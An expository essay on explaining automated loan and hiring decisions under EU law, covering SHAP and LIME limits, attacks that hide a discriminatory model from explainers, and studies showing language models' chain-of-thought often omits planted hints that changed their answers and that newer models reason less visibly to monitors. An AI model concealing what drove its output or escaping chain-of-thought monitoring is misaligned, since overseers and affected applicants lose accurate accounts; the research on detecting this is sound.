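The theorem requires an input that can vary over a range around the applicant and a baseline at least partly outside that range. It also requires a class of models rich enough to behave in any chosen way near the applicant and vary freely elsewhere. Neural networks of ordinary size meet this condition, but the proof doesn't cover the loan formula because its three yes-or-no inputs can't vary over a range.

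The guarantee concerns the worst case, and attributions may be more reliable for a bank's actual model than for B or C. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, including one on credit approval. For each dataset, they trained ten neural networks, picked 20 examples, and varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range to see how the model's output changed. They then checked how well the attributions predicted the direction of the change and whether the model was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all of these experiments. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images, where the researchers treated each pixel as a separate input.

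Explanations of even very simple models can mislead. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) uses the formula x₁ − x₂² and a person whose second input is 4. If other people's values are spread evenly from 2 to 5, the average of x₂² is 13 and her Shapley value for that input is 13 − 16 = −3. If they are spread evenly from 2 to 8, the average is 28 and her Shapley value is +12, although raising the input would still lower her score.

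#### What escapes the theorem

For a linear model, all the usual methods recover the effect of an input correctly. A bank can also restrict its model so that a higher income never lowers the score, which rules out model B. The applicant then knows without any attribution that a raise won't lower her score, but not how much it would help, because the score could be flat around her income and rise only at higher incomes.

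Gradients answer the question reliably if the change is small enough. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly with changed inputs. In their example, a tester checks whether changing ten inputs by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than the inputs do, about 20,000 runs detect a model this sensitive more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. A bank's computers could easily do that many, and a question about income alone would need far fewer.

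SHAP values correctly divide the distance from a baseline, and the theorem doesn't contradict that. The CJEU suggests telling a person how different data would have changed her result. The theorem means that the bank should find this out by changing the data and running the model, rather than from her SHAP values.

### Weight for irrelevant inputs

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) makes the more basic criticism that exact Shapley values can rank an input that made no difference to the outcome above the inputs that decided it. The paper shows this with a decision tree that has four yes-or-no inputs.

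The logic of their abstract tree could describe a bank's rule for phoning loan applicants. The bank phones an applicant if she is a new customer and exactly one of her three documents is missing. If more are missing, it returns the file. One applicant is new and has sent all three documents, so the bank doesn't phone her.

Being new made no difference to that result, because the bank wouldn't have phoned an existing customer with a complete file either. If any one of the new customer's documents had been missing, the bank would have phoned her. Yet being a new customer has the largest Shapley value, 0.17, compared with −0.12 for each document.

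This happens because the Shapley value averages over all the orders in which the facts can be learned, including those in which the documents are still unknown. If all combinations are equally likely, the bank phones 3 in 16 applicants. Among new customers it phones 3 in 8, so learning first that she is new doubles the probability of a call, but learning it last, after the three documents, does not change it.

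Janzing and colleagues showed that SHAP can give weight to an input the model never uses if the software preserves correlations between inputs. Their remedy is to fill in values independently, but that doesn't help in this example because the inputs are already independent. The model uses the input for other applicants, but not for this one.

Marques-Silva and Huang checked every rule with four yes-or-no inputs except the two that always give the same answer, 65,534 in total. In 62% of the rules, an irrelevant input got a larger value than a relevant one in at least one case. A rule counts toward that 62% even if only one of its 16 cases has the problem. Across all cases, the problem occurred in about 10%, and an irrelevant input got the largest value in about 0.2%. Nobody knows how these rates carry over to a credit model with 40 inputs.

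#### The replies

A defender of Shapley values can answer that relevance and attribution measure different things. New customers are more likely to get a call, and the value of 0.17 reflects that. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) anticipates several such criticisms, including that the examples are artificial and that other definitions of Shapley values exist. It replies that the values also fail to match the changes that would alter a prediction.

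Both sides have a point, but the applicant asked about her own case. If the bank wrote that being a new customer was the most important factor, she would reasonably but wrongly conclude that an existing customer might have been treated differently.

The critics later narrowed their claim. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) traced the problem to the function v, whose value the Shapley formula divides among the inputs, rather than to the formula itself. SHAP sets v to the average output when only some inputs are known. Their strictest replacement sets v to 1 if the known inputs guarantee the actual outcome, and to 0 otherwise. In the example, only the three documents together guarantee that the bank won't phone, so each gets a score of one third and being a new customer gets zero.

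This repair would suit a legal explanation better, but for a model with several hundred trees, it may take nearly all the inputs to guarantee a refusal, and these would then all get similar small shares. Checking guarantees is also slow for large models. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, still describe SHAP as lacking rigour and recommend logic-based methods.

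Other researchers doubt that a better formula would meet people's needs. Kumar and colleagues argued in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) that Shapley values don't naturally serve the purposes for which people want explanations.

### When methods disagree

In 2022, Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues studied whether different methods give the same explanation for a prediction. They interviewed 25 data scientists, most of whom had come across conflicting explanations at work, and then compared six methods on tabular, text and image data. They measured, for example, whether two methods picked the same top inputs, ranked them in the same order and agreed on whether each raised or lowered the output. The methods often disagreed. When shown conflicting explanations, many practitioners chose out of habit, for example by picking a familiar method,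 or didn't know how to choose.

Bordt and colleagues give the example of a model that uses US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. For one person, SHAP gave a large weight to age, while an attribution based on counterfactuals put capital gains first. Neither result is wrong, because the methods measure different things. But a company that is allowed to use either method can choose which of the two inputs to mention.

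Agreement between methods wouldn't prove much either. LIME and SHAP both examine the model with artificial records, so they can share an error.

### Hiding a discriminatory model

In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues used this weakness to make both methods produce misleading explanations. Many of the artificial records combine values that rarely occur together, so software can learn to tell them from real people's records. The researchers built a system that used only race or gender to decide about real people, but used harmless inputs for records that looked artificial. Because LIME and SHAP rely heavily on such records, their explanations often ranked a harmless input as the most important. The researchers showed this with data on criminal defendants, local crime rates and German loans, and found that the technique worked better against LIME than SHAP.

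The experiment shows that if a company had a reason to cheat, an explanation that reveals no problem is no evidence that the model has none. It doesn't show that companies do this, and a bank caught with such a system would have trouble presenting it as an accident.

A regulator could catch this particular trick without an explanation method. If she changes only the gender in a real applicant's record, the result usually still looks like a real person's record, so the system would treat it as real and change its decision. In 2023, Zachariah Carmichael and Walter Scheirer proposed detecting such systems by checking whether a model's outputs differ between an explanation method's queries and ordinary ones.

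Work since 2025 has dealt more with subtler manipulation. *X Hacking* (2025), by Rahul Sharma and colleagues, shows that a company can do this without a hidden second model, by automatically training many models of similar accuracy and keeping one whose SHAP values look harmless. This works best when the inputs contain overlapping information, which is also when Caraker and colleagues found rankings to be unstable. A regulator could therefore use the Caraker team's statistical test, which needs at least five retrained models, as a warning that a company could have chosen its ranking, though the test couldn't show that it did.

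Another line of work uses cryptography to prevent cheating. In *ExpProof* (2025), Chhavi Yadav and colleagues propose that a company commit to a model and then prove, without revealing the model, that it computed a LIME explanation correctly from it. That would stop a bank from inventing an explanation or swapping models after a complaint, but it wouldn't stop the 2020 attack, in which LIME ran as intended on a model designed to mislead it.

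### The argument from opposed interests

Bordt and colleagues, who work in computer science, law and philosophy, argue that post hoc explanations are unsuitable for disputes even without an attack of this kind. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The party that must explain a decision also chooses the method of explanation.
2. Its interests oppose the recipient's, because she may use the explanation to contest the decision.
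3. For a complex model, many different explanations are defensible, and there is no correct one to compare them with.
4. The party will therefore choose an explanation that protects it, so the explanation cannot serve the recipient.

#### Who chooses the method

None of the EU provisions prescribes an explanation method, so the first premise is currently true. A harmonised standard or a court could change that by specifying the method, the baseline, the reference cases and how the software fills in missing values. The Wiesbaden court did a little of this when it told SCHUFA to rank its factors.

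Fixed settings would make it harder to tailor an explanation, but the company would still choose the model. On a diabetes dataset, Bordt and colleagues compared a linear regression with a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. The two agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even for patients who got the same prediction from both. On German credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another of similar accuracy, and a regulator would find it hard to forbid a bank to use either model.

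A more modest rule would require the bank to choose and record its explanation method before making any decisions, so that it could not look for the most convenient explanation after each complaint.

#### Whether interests are opposed

The second premise fits a discrimination claim best, because a bank that suspects that its model disadvantages women has little reason to send a customer the explanation that would prove it.

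Many disputes are less hostile. If a credit agency recorded someone else's arrears under the applicant's name, the bank loses a good customer, and an accurate explanation helps the bank and the applicant find the mistake. False explanations are also risky for companies now that authorities fine them for inadequate answers. Bordt and colleagues accept that explanations are useful where the parties share a goal, such as when a manufacturer and doctors work together on diagnostic software.

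They also treat the developer and the user of a system as one party with the same interests. Under the AI Act, the two are often separate companies. A bank that buys a scoring model wants to know its weaknesses, while the provider wants to sell the model. But a provider that builds the explanation function before the sale doesn't know who will be refused, so it can't adapt the explanation to a particular complaint.

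#### How much room there is

Plenty of evidence supports the third premise. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person in the German credit data, using a common type of model. In another example, they nearly reversed the importance of two inputs by changing only the group of people that SHAP compared the applicant with.

Many explanations are defensible, but each must be true of the model. All of those counterfactuals are true, but a bank that claims a direct debit would have helped when it wouldn't is making a false statement. The bank can still choose which true statements to give and how to divide joint effects. The law can narrow that choice by requiring certain content, such as all the data that lowered the score and every change that would have reversed the decision by itself.

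The conclusion is therefore too strong. Even a self-serving selection of reasons can help the applicant if it includes the arrears, because she may know that the record is wrong. She can also use a true counterfactual when she reapplies, no matter how many others the bank left out. But she can't infer from a harmless-looking explanation that the bank treated her fairly.

#### Access for a regulator

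An examiner can check whether an explanation is true only if she can run the model. Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner with this access no longer needs the explanation. She can test the decisions directly, for instance by comparing approval rates for men and women on data she has chosen.

This is convincing for discrimination, and data protection authorities and the AI Office already have powers to demand such access. Bordt and colleagues warn that an examiner would still need a lot of staff and money to investigate a system that a large team built.

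But group statistics don't explain why the bank refused the applicant, so they can't replace the explanation she is owed. An authority could also use its access to check such explanations. It could sample those a bank has sent, run the model on the same records, and check whether each stated change would have altered the result. It would have to confirm that the model is the one the bank uses, since the bank might show it a different version.

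#### Models that need no separate explanation

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that organisations should use models that people can follow from the start. She reasons that if an explanation matched a complex model perfectly, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the person who receives it can't tell whether her case is one of them.

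Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. She and her colleagues predicted arrest within two years about as accurately as COMPAS using three rules. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. A defendant can check whether the rules were applied to him correctly. He can also see, and object, that they treat men and women differently, which a SHAP chart might not have revealed.

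A common objection to interpretable models is that they are less accurate, and Krutský and colleagues refer to a trade-off that researchers have observed in practice. Depending on the task, the difference can be large, as with X-rays, where single pixels mean nothing, or small, as with tables of credit data. In the experiments by Bordt and colleagues, a complex model predicted credit risk with 76% accuracy and a logistic regression with 74%. On the diabetes data, the gap was three percentage points.

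Losing two percentage points of accuracy matters to a large lender. On a million applications, it would mean 20,000 more wrong predictions, some of which would be refusals of people who would have repaid. A logistic regression with 20 inputs is also harder to follow than three rules, and a model short enough to fit in a letter might lose more accuracy.

Interpretable models don't remove the lender's discretion either, because several scorecards may be equally accurate and the lender can pick the one that looks best. Bordt and colleagues expect such models to be harder to manipulate, but in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested this with a dishonest company. An applicant can at least see what the chosen scorecard counts, so if it awards points for her postcode, she can ask why.

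Bordt and colleagues wrote that a strict duty to explain in the final AI Act would rule out black-box models for high-risk uses. Article 13 didn't become that strict. The GDPR is stricter, because the CJEU requires a true account of each automated decision and doesn't accept complexity as an excuse. A lender that still prefers a complex model should be able to show how much accuracy it would lose by using the best scorecard it could build. Annex IV of the AI Act will require providers to document such trade-offs, so an authority can ask for this comparison from December 2027.

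## Explanations written by language models

A language model can write a reason for its decision in ordinary sentences. Suppose the retailer replaces its CV-scoring tool with one built on a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word (a token). The tool takes the job advertisement and a CV as input and outputs "invite" or "reject" with a reason. The applicant with eight years of experience and a two-year gap receives the reason "We were looking for someone with more recent experience of stock-control software."

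If no recruiter really reviewed the result, *Dun & Bradstreet* requires an account of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the applicant's data. The model wrote its explanation by predicting likely text, so the reason it gave may not be the one that made the difference. If the tool would have invited her with the same software experience but no gap, the letter is misleading.

### Attribution over words

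The software company could instead compute an attribution for every word in the CV, by masking words and recording how the output changes. This works for the decision, because the probability of "invite" is a number that SHAP can divide among the words. A written reason is text rather than a number, so it needs a workaround. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) describes the usual one, which is to measure how likely the model still is to write the same text when words in the CV are masked. The attribution then shows what the wording of the letter depended on, but the decision may have depended on something else.

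Words also change each other's meaning. Suppose "never missed a deadline" raises an applicant's score by 10 points. Without "never", the phrase lowers the score by 10, and without "missed", or without both words, it has no effect. A Shapley value averages a word's effect over both orders in which the two words can be added, which gives +10 for "never" and 0 for "missed". Both values are correct, but a recruiter would conclude that the tool gives applicants points for the word "never".

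Methods that score combinations of words avoid this, but most can handle only about 20 inputs. An 800-word CV contains 319,600 pairs of words and about 85 million groups of three. SPEX can handle about 1,000 inputs by assuming that only a few combinations matter and searching for those. It reproduced the outputs of fairly small language models up to 20% more faithfully than word-by-word methods. By its own formula, though, explaining a 1,000-word text takes roughly 38,000 runs of the model. The software company might pay for that when one applicant complains, but it is unlikely to do so for every rejection.

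Faster methods lose some accuracy. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) reports that splitting inputs of 2,048 tokens into overlapping chunks cut the computing time from 1,230 to 690 seconds per 1,000 examples, but lowered a measure of faithfulness from 0.58 to 0.54. Even a small loss could matter for a CV, because an employment gap only appears when one compares dates, and these may be in different chunks.

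Even a perfect attribution would not give a reason. If it put most of the weight on "2021" and "2023", the recruiter would still have to guess whether the model had inferred a gap, estimated the applicant's age or treated her experience as out of date.

### Testing written reasoning with planted hints

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is more likely to reflect the procedure "actually applied" than a reason added afterwards, because the model uses it as input when producing the answer. But other parts of the input can affect the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

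Anthropic tested for this in a 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a professor's opinion or an answer key in the question's metadata.
3. If the model switches to the hinted option, treat the hint as the cause.
4. Check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint and relies on it.

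*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so detail is not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights. Each answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints. The rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Among the types of hint, the rate was lowest for an earlier answer attributed to the model itself (35.5%), followed by the user's opinion (53.9%). A recruiter's remark in an applicant's file could have the same effect as a user's opinion.

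Applicants usually see only the final text. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) therefore checked the reasoning and the visible answer separately in 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced the model:

| Where the hint appears | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and visible answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

So about two thirds of the visible answers left out something that had influenced them. The count is based on keywords, so even an answer that mentions the hint may not state that the hint influenced it.

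*Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a more recent test, covered 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Anthropic had written in several model reports that its newer models hardly used such hints, which would make the test uninformative. The test found that these models still use them, though less often when the hint is wrong. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often and rarely mentioned them. All 30 models acknowledged wrong hints in their reasoning more often than correct ones.

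The exact percentages depend on how the reasoning is graded. The rerun could not reproduce the 2025 figures for DeepSeek-R1. R1 appeared far more faithful than in the original study when Claude Opus 4.8 judged the transcripts, but the older Claude 3 Opus judged the same transcripts and came close to the original figure. Young also reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. I would not rely on any single figure, but none of these studies found a model whose reasoning always mentions what changed its answer.

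Training may improve this. In one example in *CRoS* (2026), seven models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one suggested by a hint, and most wrote plausible reasoning for the wrong answer. The model trained with the paper's method was more explicit about the hint. Selected examples like this don't show how a model trained this way would explain a rejected application.

### Checking a rejection letter by rerunning the tool

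An applicant's name can act like a planted hint. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) gave models pairs of CVs that were identical except for the name, and found that the racial bias reversed direction between model generations. A tool could write a sensible reason for every rejection even when the name decided the outcome. An employer can detect this by comparing decisions on such pairs, without reading the reasons, but has to repeat the test whenever the software company changes the model or the prompt.

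The software company can check a single letter in a similar way, by adding the missing software experience to the CV and running the tool again. The company should run each version several times, because the same input can produce different answers. In the 30-model rerun, Claude Opus 4.1 first answered some questions wrongly, then got about 31% of them right when asked again without any hint.

Suppose the tool invites the applicant in 2 of 20 runs with her real CV, in 3 with the software experience added, and in 15 with the gap removed. The letter then gave the wrong reason for her rejection. If the tool instead invites her in 9 of 20 runs with her real CV, the rejection was partly due to chance, and a letter is unlikely to mention that.

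### Newer models may write down less

The chain of thought may become less informative as models improve. In its report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI acknowledged a "substantial decrease" in how well the model's chain of thought can be monitored (quoted in The Stack, *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*). Anthropic's Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

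In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI expects the trend to continue. Models that predict text better can do more without written reasoning, and some kinds of training make models better at controlling what they write in that reasoning. OpenAI calls its measures of both abilities imperfect proxies. Sorting a CV is much easier than the problems in these tests, so the tool may not need written reasoning to reach a decision.

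The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI testing body, defines monitorability as how well one can tell what a system is doing and whether it works as intended. This is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, because a monitor that reads thousands of chains of thought can discover that a tool often penalises career breaks even if half of them never mention it. But an applicant receives only one letter explaining the decision, and that letter may omit the penalty.

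### Translating internal activity into text

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes for each token, instead of what it writes. One established technique breaks these down into recognisable features, but even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, according to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026). Someone would have to choose which to report to the applicant.

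Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translate activations directly into sentences. They train two models together, both derived from the model under study. The first turns an activation into a short text. The second sees only the text and tries to rebuild the activation from it. The researchers measure success as

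1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activation) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the mean, and 1 is perfect. The pairs score 0.3 to 0.4 after a first round of training on summaries written by Claude, and 0.6 to 0.8 after further training.

The explanations can reveal information that is missing from the model's output. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The explanations of its activations referred to a user whose first language was Russian, which led the researchers to faulty training data. In a separate test, the researchers edited an explanation so that a planned rhyme on "rabbit" became one on "mouse", converted the change back into numbers and added it to the model's activations. The model's rhyme changed accordingly about half the time.

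But the texts also contain invented details. A description may get the theme right, such as a royal dynasty, but name a king who does not appear in the original text. In a rejection letter, a similar mistake could turn "career break" into "career break to raise children", and the retailer would appear to be admitting discrimination.

A good reconstruction score doesn't guarantee that the sentences are true either. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* trained one such pair starting from implausible descriptions. That pair rebuilt activations almost as accurately as a normal pair, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. The second model only needs text it can decode, whether or not the text is true.

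Lindsey writes that improving, evaluating and deploying monitoring methods that inspect activations directly is becoming more urgent, because models may put less of their thinking into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider their translations especially suited to audits, where the translations suggest hypotheses to investigate. A wrong hypothesis takes up an auditor's time, but a false sentence in a letter to an applicant breaches the duty to explain. The retailer should therefore at most use these methods to find possible reasons, and then test those reasons by changing the CV and running the tool again.

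### Are human reasons any better?

One view is that the reasons a language model gives for a decision are a justification it composed, not an explanation of the decision. Kang and colleagues hold this view, describing the stated reasons as just another output, with the same limitations as the model's other outputs.

The opposing view is that recruiters and officials explain their decisions no more accurately than models do, and the law accepts their reasons. There is good evidence for the first claim. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. When asked why, none of them mentioned its position. This is much like the hint test, with people in place of models. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) adds that models' step-by-step reasoning resembles people's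 "fast thinking", and calls it odd to expect flawless reasoning from models on problems that most people couldn't solve without mistakes. However, that comparison concerns how well models reason, and is little evidence of whether they report their reasons correctly.

If a rejected applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, EU employment law requires the employer to prove that there was none, so the employer's word is not enough. A recruiter can also be questioned about her reasons, and she may feel bound to apply them to the next applicant. When a language model writes the rejection letter, the reason it gives binds nobody unless the employer adopts it as a rule.

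There is also a practical reason to expect more from a model than from a recruiter. The retailer can give a model the same CV twenty times with one detail changed, whereas a recruiter would remember the earlier versions. One model may also handle every application the retailer receives, so a hidden preference affects far more people than one recruiter's would.

The first view fits the law better for fully automated rejections, because the CJEU interprets the GDPR as requiring an explanation of what was applied, even if people are equally bad at reporting their own reasons. The comparison with people is more persuasive under Article 86 of the AI Act, where a recruiter decides with the tool's help and her own reason is a main element of the decision. But she must actually have had that reason. If she just clicks to approve the model's letter, the retailer is presenting the model's text as her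 judgement.

Justifications are still useful. If the letter says that the job requires a forklift licence and the applicant has none, she can check both claims, but not whether the retailer invited other people without a licence.

The retailer could also have the tool designed so that the stated reason is always the real one. The language model would only fill in a form, with entries such as "forklift licence: no" and "years of experience: 8", and a published scorecard would determine the outcome. Young describes a related method that turns a question into program code and runs it, so that the stated steps are the ones that produce the answer. That method doesn't suit open-ended questions, and a form would miss strengths that nobody had thought to include. But an applicant could correct a wrong entry and recalculate her score.

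### What the AI Act requires from the model's maker

A tool for screening job applicants is high-risk whatever technology it uses. The software company that sells it must give the retailer that buys it the information required by Article 13 of the AI Act, even if another company made the underlying language model. If the retailer instead uses an ordinary chatbot to sort CVs, the retailer probably becomes the provider itself, because it is giving a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose.

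Under the Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that can perform many different tasks. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required makers of these models to give documentation to companies that build AI systems on them. The documentation must help those companies understand the model's capabilities and limitations and meet their own duties under the Act. Annex XII lists the minimum content, including the tasks the model is meant for, its architecture, the maximum length of its input, and the type and origin of its training data. The annex doesn't require a way to explain individual outputs. Makers can protect their trade secrets, and free and open-source models are exempt from this duty unless they pose systemic risks.

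From December 2027, the software company could also use the written agreement required by Article 25(4) to ask for complete chains of thought, a fixed model version, and notice before any change. A small software company may not be able to get these terms from one of the largest AI developers.

The retailer is not itself entitled to the documentation under Article 53, so it depends on the software company's instructions and on what the model's maker publishes. OpenAI published the finding that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to report such changes.

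The choice of model also limits what the software company can pass on. In the 30-model rerun, the newest Claude models and all the GPT and Gemini models exposed only a summary of their reasoning. A company using one of these models can't record the full reasoning and has to trust that the summary is accurate. With an open-weight model, it can store the complete reasoning, keep the exact version that rejected the applicant, and examine its activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released code, along with trained translators for several open-weight models. A software company that expects to have to explain individual rejections may therefore prefer an open-weight model, even if a closed one reads CVs slightly better.

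## Whether explanations help people oversee a system

The loan officer, recruiter or radiologist who works with a high-risk AI system needs explanations too, because the AI Act expects her to overrule the system when it is wrong. A provider might show her attribution scores or a heat map, hoping she will notice more mistakes. Researchers have tested whether such explanations help in experiments with clinicians, recruiters, lenders and factory workers, and the results are mixed.

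### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must enable the people in charge of oversight, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies
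- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available"
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system.

The 2026 amendment left this wording unchanged but postponed the article along with Article 13. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Exceptions are possible for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

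Heat maps and attribution scores are presumably "interpretation tools", which the article gives as one example of what can help but doesn't require a provider to build. The provider can also leave some oversight measures, such as staff training, to the deployer.

The provider only has to help people stay aware of automation bias, so an on-screen warning such as "This score may be wrong" might be enough. The article doesn't mention the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, which is the tendency to reject a system's advice even when it is right.

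*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that Article 14 is aimed particularly at risks that persist after a system has met the Act's other requirements, including those on data, transparency and accuracy. The overseer therefore has to catch the errors that testing missed, which are likely to be unusual.

A provider could also find that two of the duties conflict. If a heat map helps radiologists interpret a diagnosis but also makes them accept more wrong diagnoses, adding it would help the provider meet the duty on interpretation but make it harder to meet the one on automation bias.

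### How an explanation is supposed to expose an error

Suppose the retailer's CV tool gives an applicant 58 points, and a panel beside the score shows that her two-year employment gap counted most against her. The panel helps the recruiter catch a mistake only if all of this happens:

1. She reads the panel.
2. She takes it as information about the tool ("it marks people down for gaps") and not about the applicant ("the gap makes her a weaker candidate").
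3. The panel is faithful to the model, and the mistake is visible in it.
4. She knows enough about the job to see that the gap is a bad reason.
5. She overrides the score, even if that takes time or annoys her manager.

People may not read explanations closely. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that participants did not look at every explanation in detail, contrary to the study's initial assumption. Errors can also be hard to spot, because saliency maps for wrong findings often look like maps for correct ones.

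### Clinicians and a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested explanations in which the mistake was visible in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states and showed them descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be a cause.

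Each clinician first saw two patients without AI advice, then six more with a model's predictions. For three of those six, the predictions came from a standard model, and for the other three they came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that predicted pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. A clinician who understood such a map had good reason to ignore the prediction.

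The table adds the changes that Jabbour and colleagues measured to the clinicians' accuracy without AI.

| AI advice | Accuracy without heat maps | Accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Heat maps reduced that loss by only about two points, which was not statistically significant. The margin of error runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the heat maps may have helped somewhat but are very unlikely to have eliminated the loss.

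One reason may be that nearly 67% of the participants didn't know that models could be systematically biased, according to Healthcare Dive. A clinician who doesn't suspect that a model might use age as a shortcut will at most be puzzled when an explanation highlights bones. The researchers suggested that training, or explanations in words, might work better. Clinicians in a real hospital would also see more than three biased predictions, and might learn from how their patients fared.

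Simpler explanations also carry risks. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. When the system recommended the wrong drug and gave a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians made significantly worse choices.

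### Trust, understanding and better decisions

Studies of explanations measure different outcomes that are easy to confuse. Trust is the confidence people say they have in a system. Understanding means they can tell what the model relied on, or what it would do in another case. Neither guarantees better decisions, which are the purpose of Article 14. Trust also differs from reliance, so *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, measured participants' trust in the system separately from how often they used its predictions.

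Several results show that explanations can inspire trust or confidence without improving decisions. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* includes a survey in which 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM heat maps highly for trust and understandability, but the survey didn't test whether the maps improved their diagnoses.

The review also covers an experiment that did test this, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with a model's prediction, and finally with a saliency map as well. The prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding the map raised it only to 88.5%, which was not a significant gain, even though the map came last and any benefit from practice would have made it look more helpful.

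In an experiment led by Maria De-Arteaga, a system predicted from online biographies whether people were teachers or professors, and participants could override its predictions. ScienceBlog reports that explanations of the predictions gave participants a false sense of fairness and accuracy but did not make their decisions better or fairer.

#### Better on average and worse at catching errors

Explanations can raise average accuracy while making oversight worse. Suppose a system is right about 90 of 100 applications and wrong about 10, and the overseer can't tell which are which. Each application has only two possible outcomes, so rejecting wrong advice always gives the right decision. Without explanations, she accepts 80% of the system's advice, whether right or wrong, so she decides 74 applications correctly and catches two of the system's errors. Explanations make her more trusting, and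 she accepts 90%. She then decides 82 applications correctly but catches only one error.

| | Accepts 80% | Accepts 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 72 of 90 | 81 of 90 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Right decisions in total | 74 | 82 |

She makes eight more right decisions but catches half as many of the system's errors. If she accepted everything, she would get 90 right and catch no errors, which is the same result the system would get without her.

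*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result. *Nature Medicine* published the paper in August 2026, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. In the study, 623 lay people judged whether moles were cancerous, and 153 primary care physicians named possible diagnoses for skin conditions.

In a study of clinical diagnosis, every form of explanation made lay people more accurate, but largely because they deferred to the AI (HospiMedica, *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*). Explanations written by a language model were especially persuasive and increased lay people's confidence. Non-experts tended to trust the AI's advice even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to recognise the mistakes (Zewe, *The benefits of medical AI assistance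 vary based on user expertise*).

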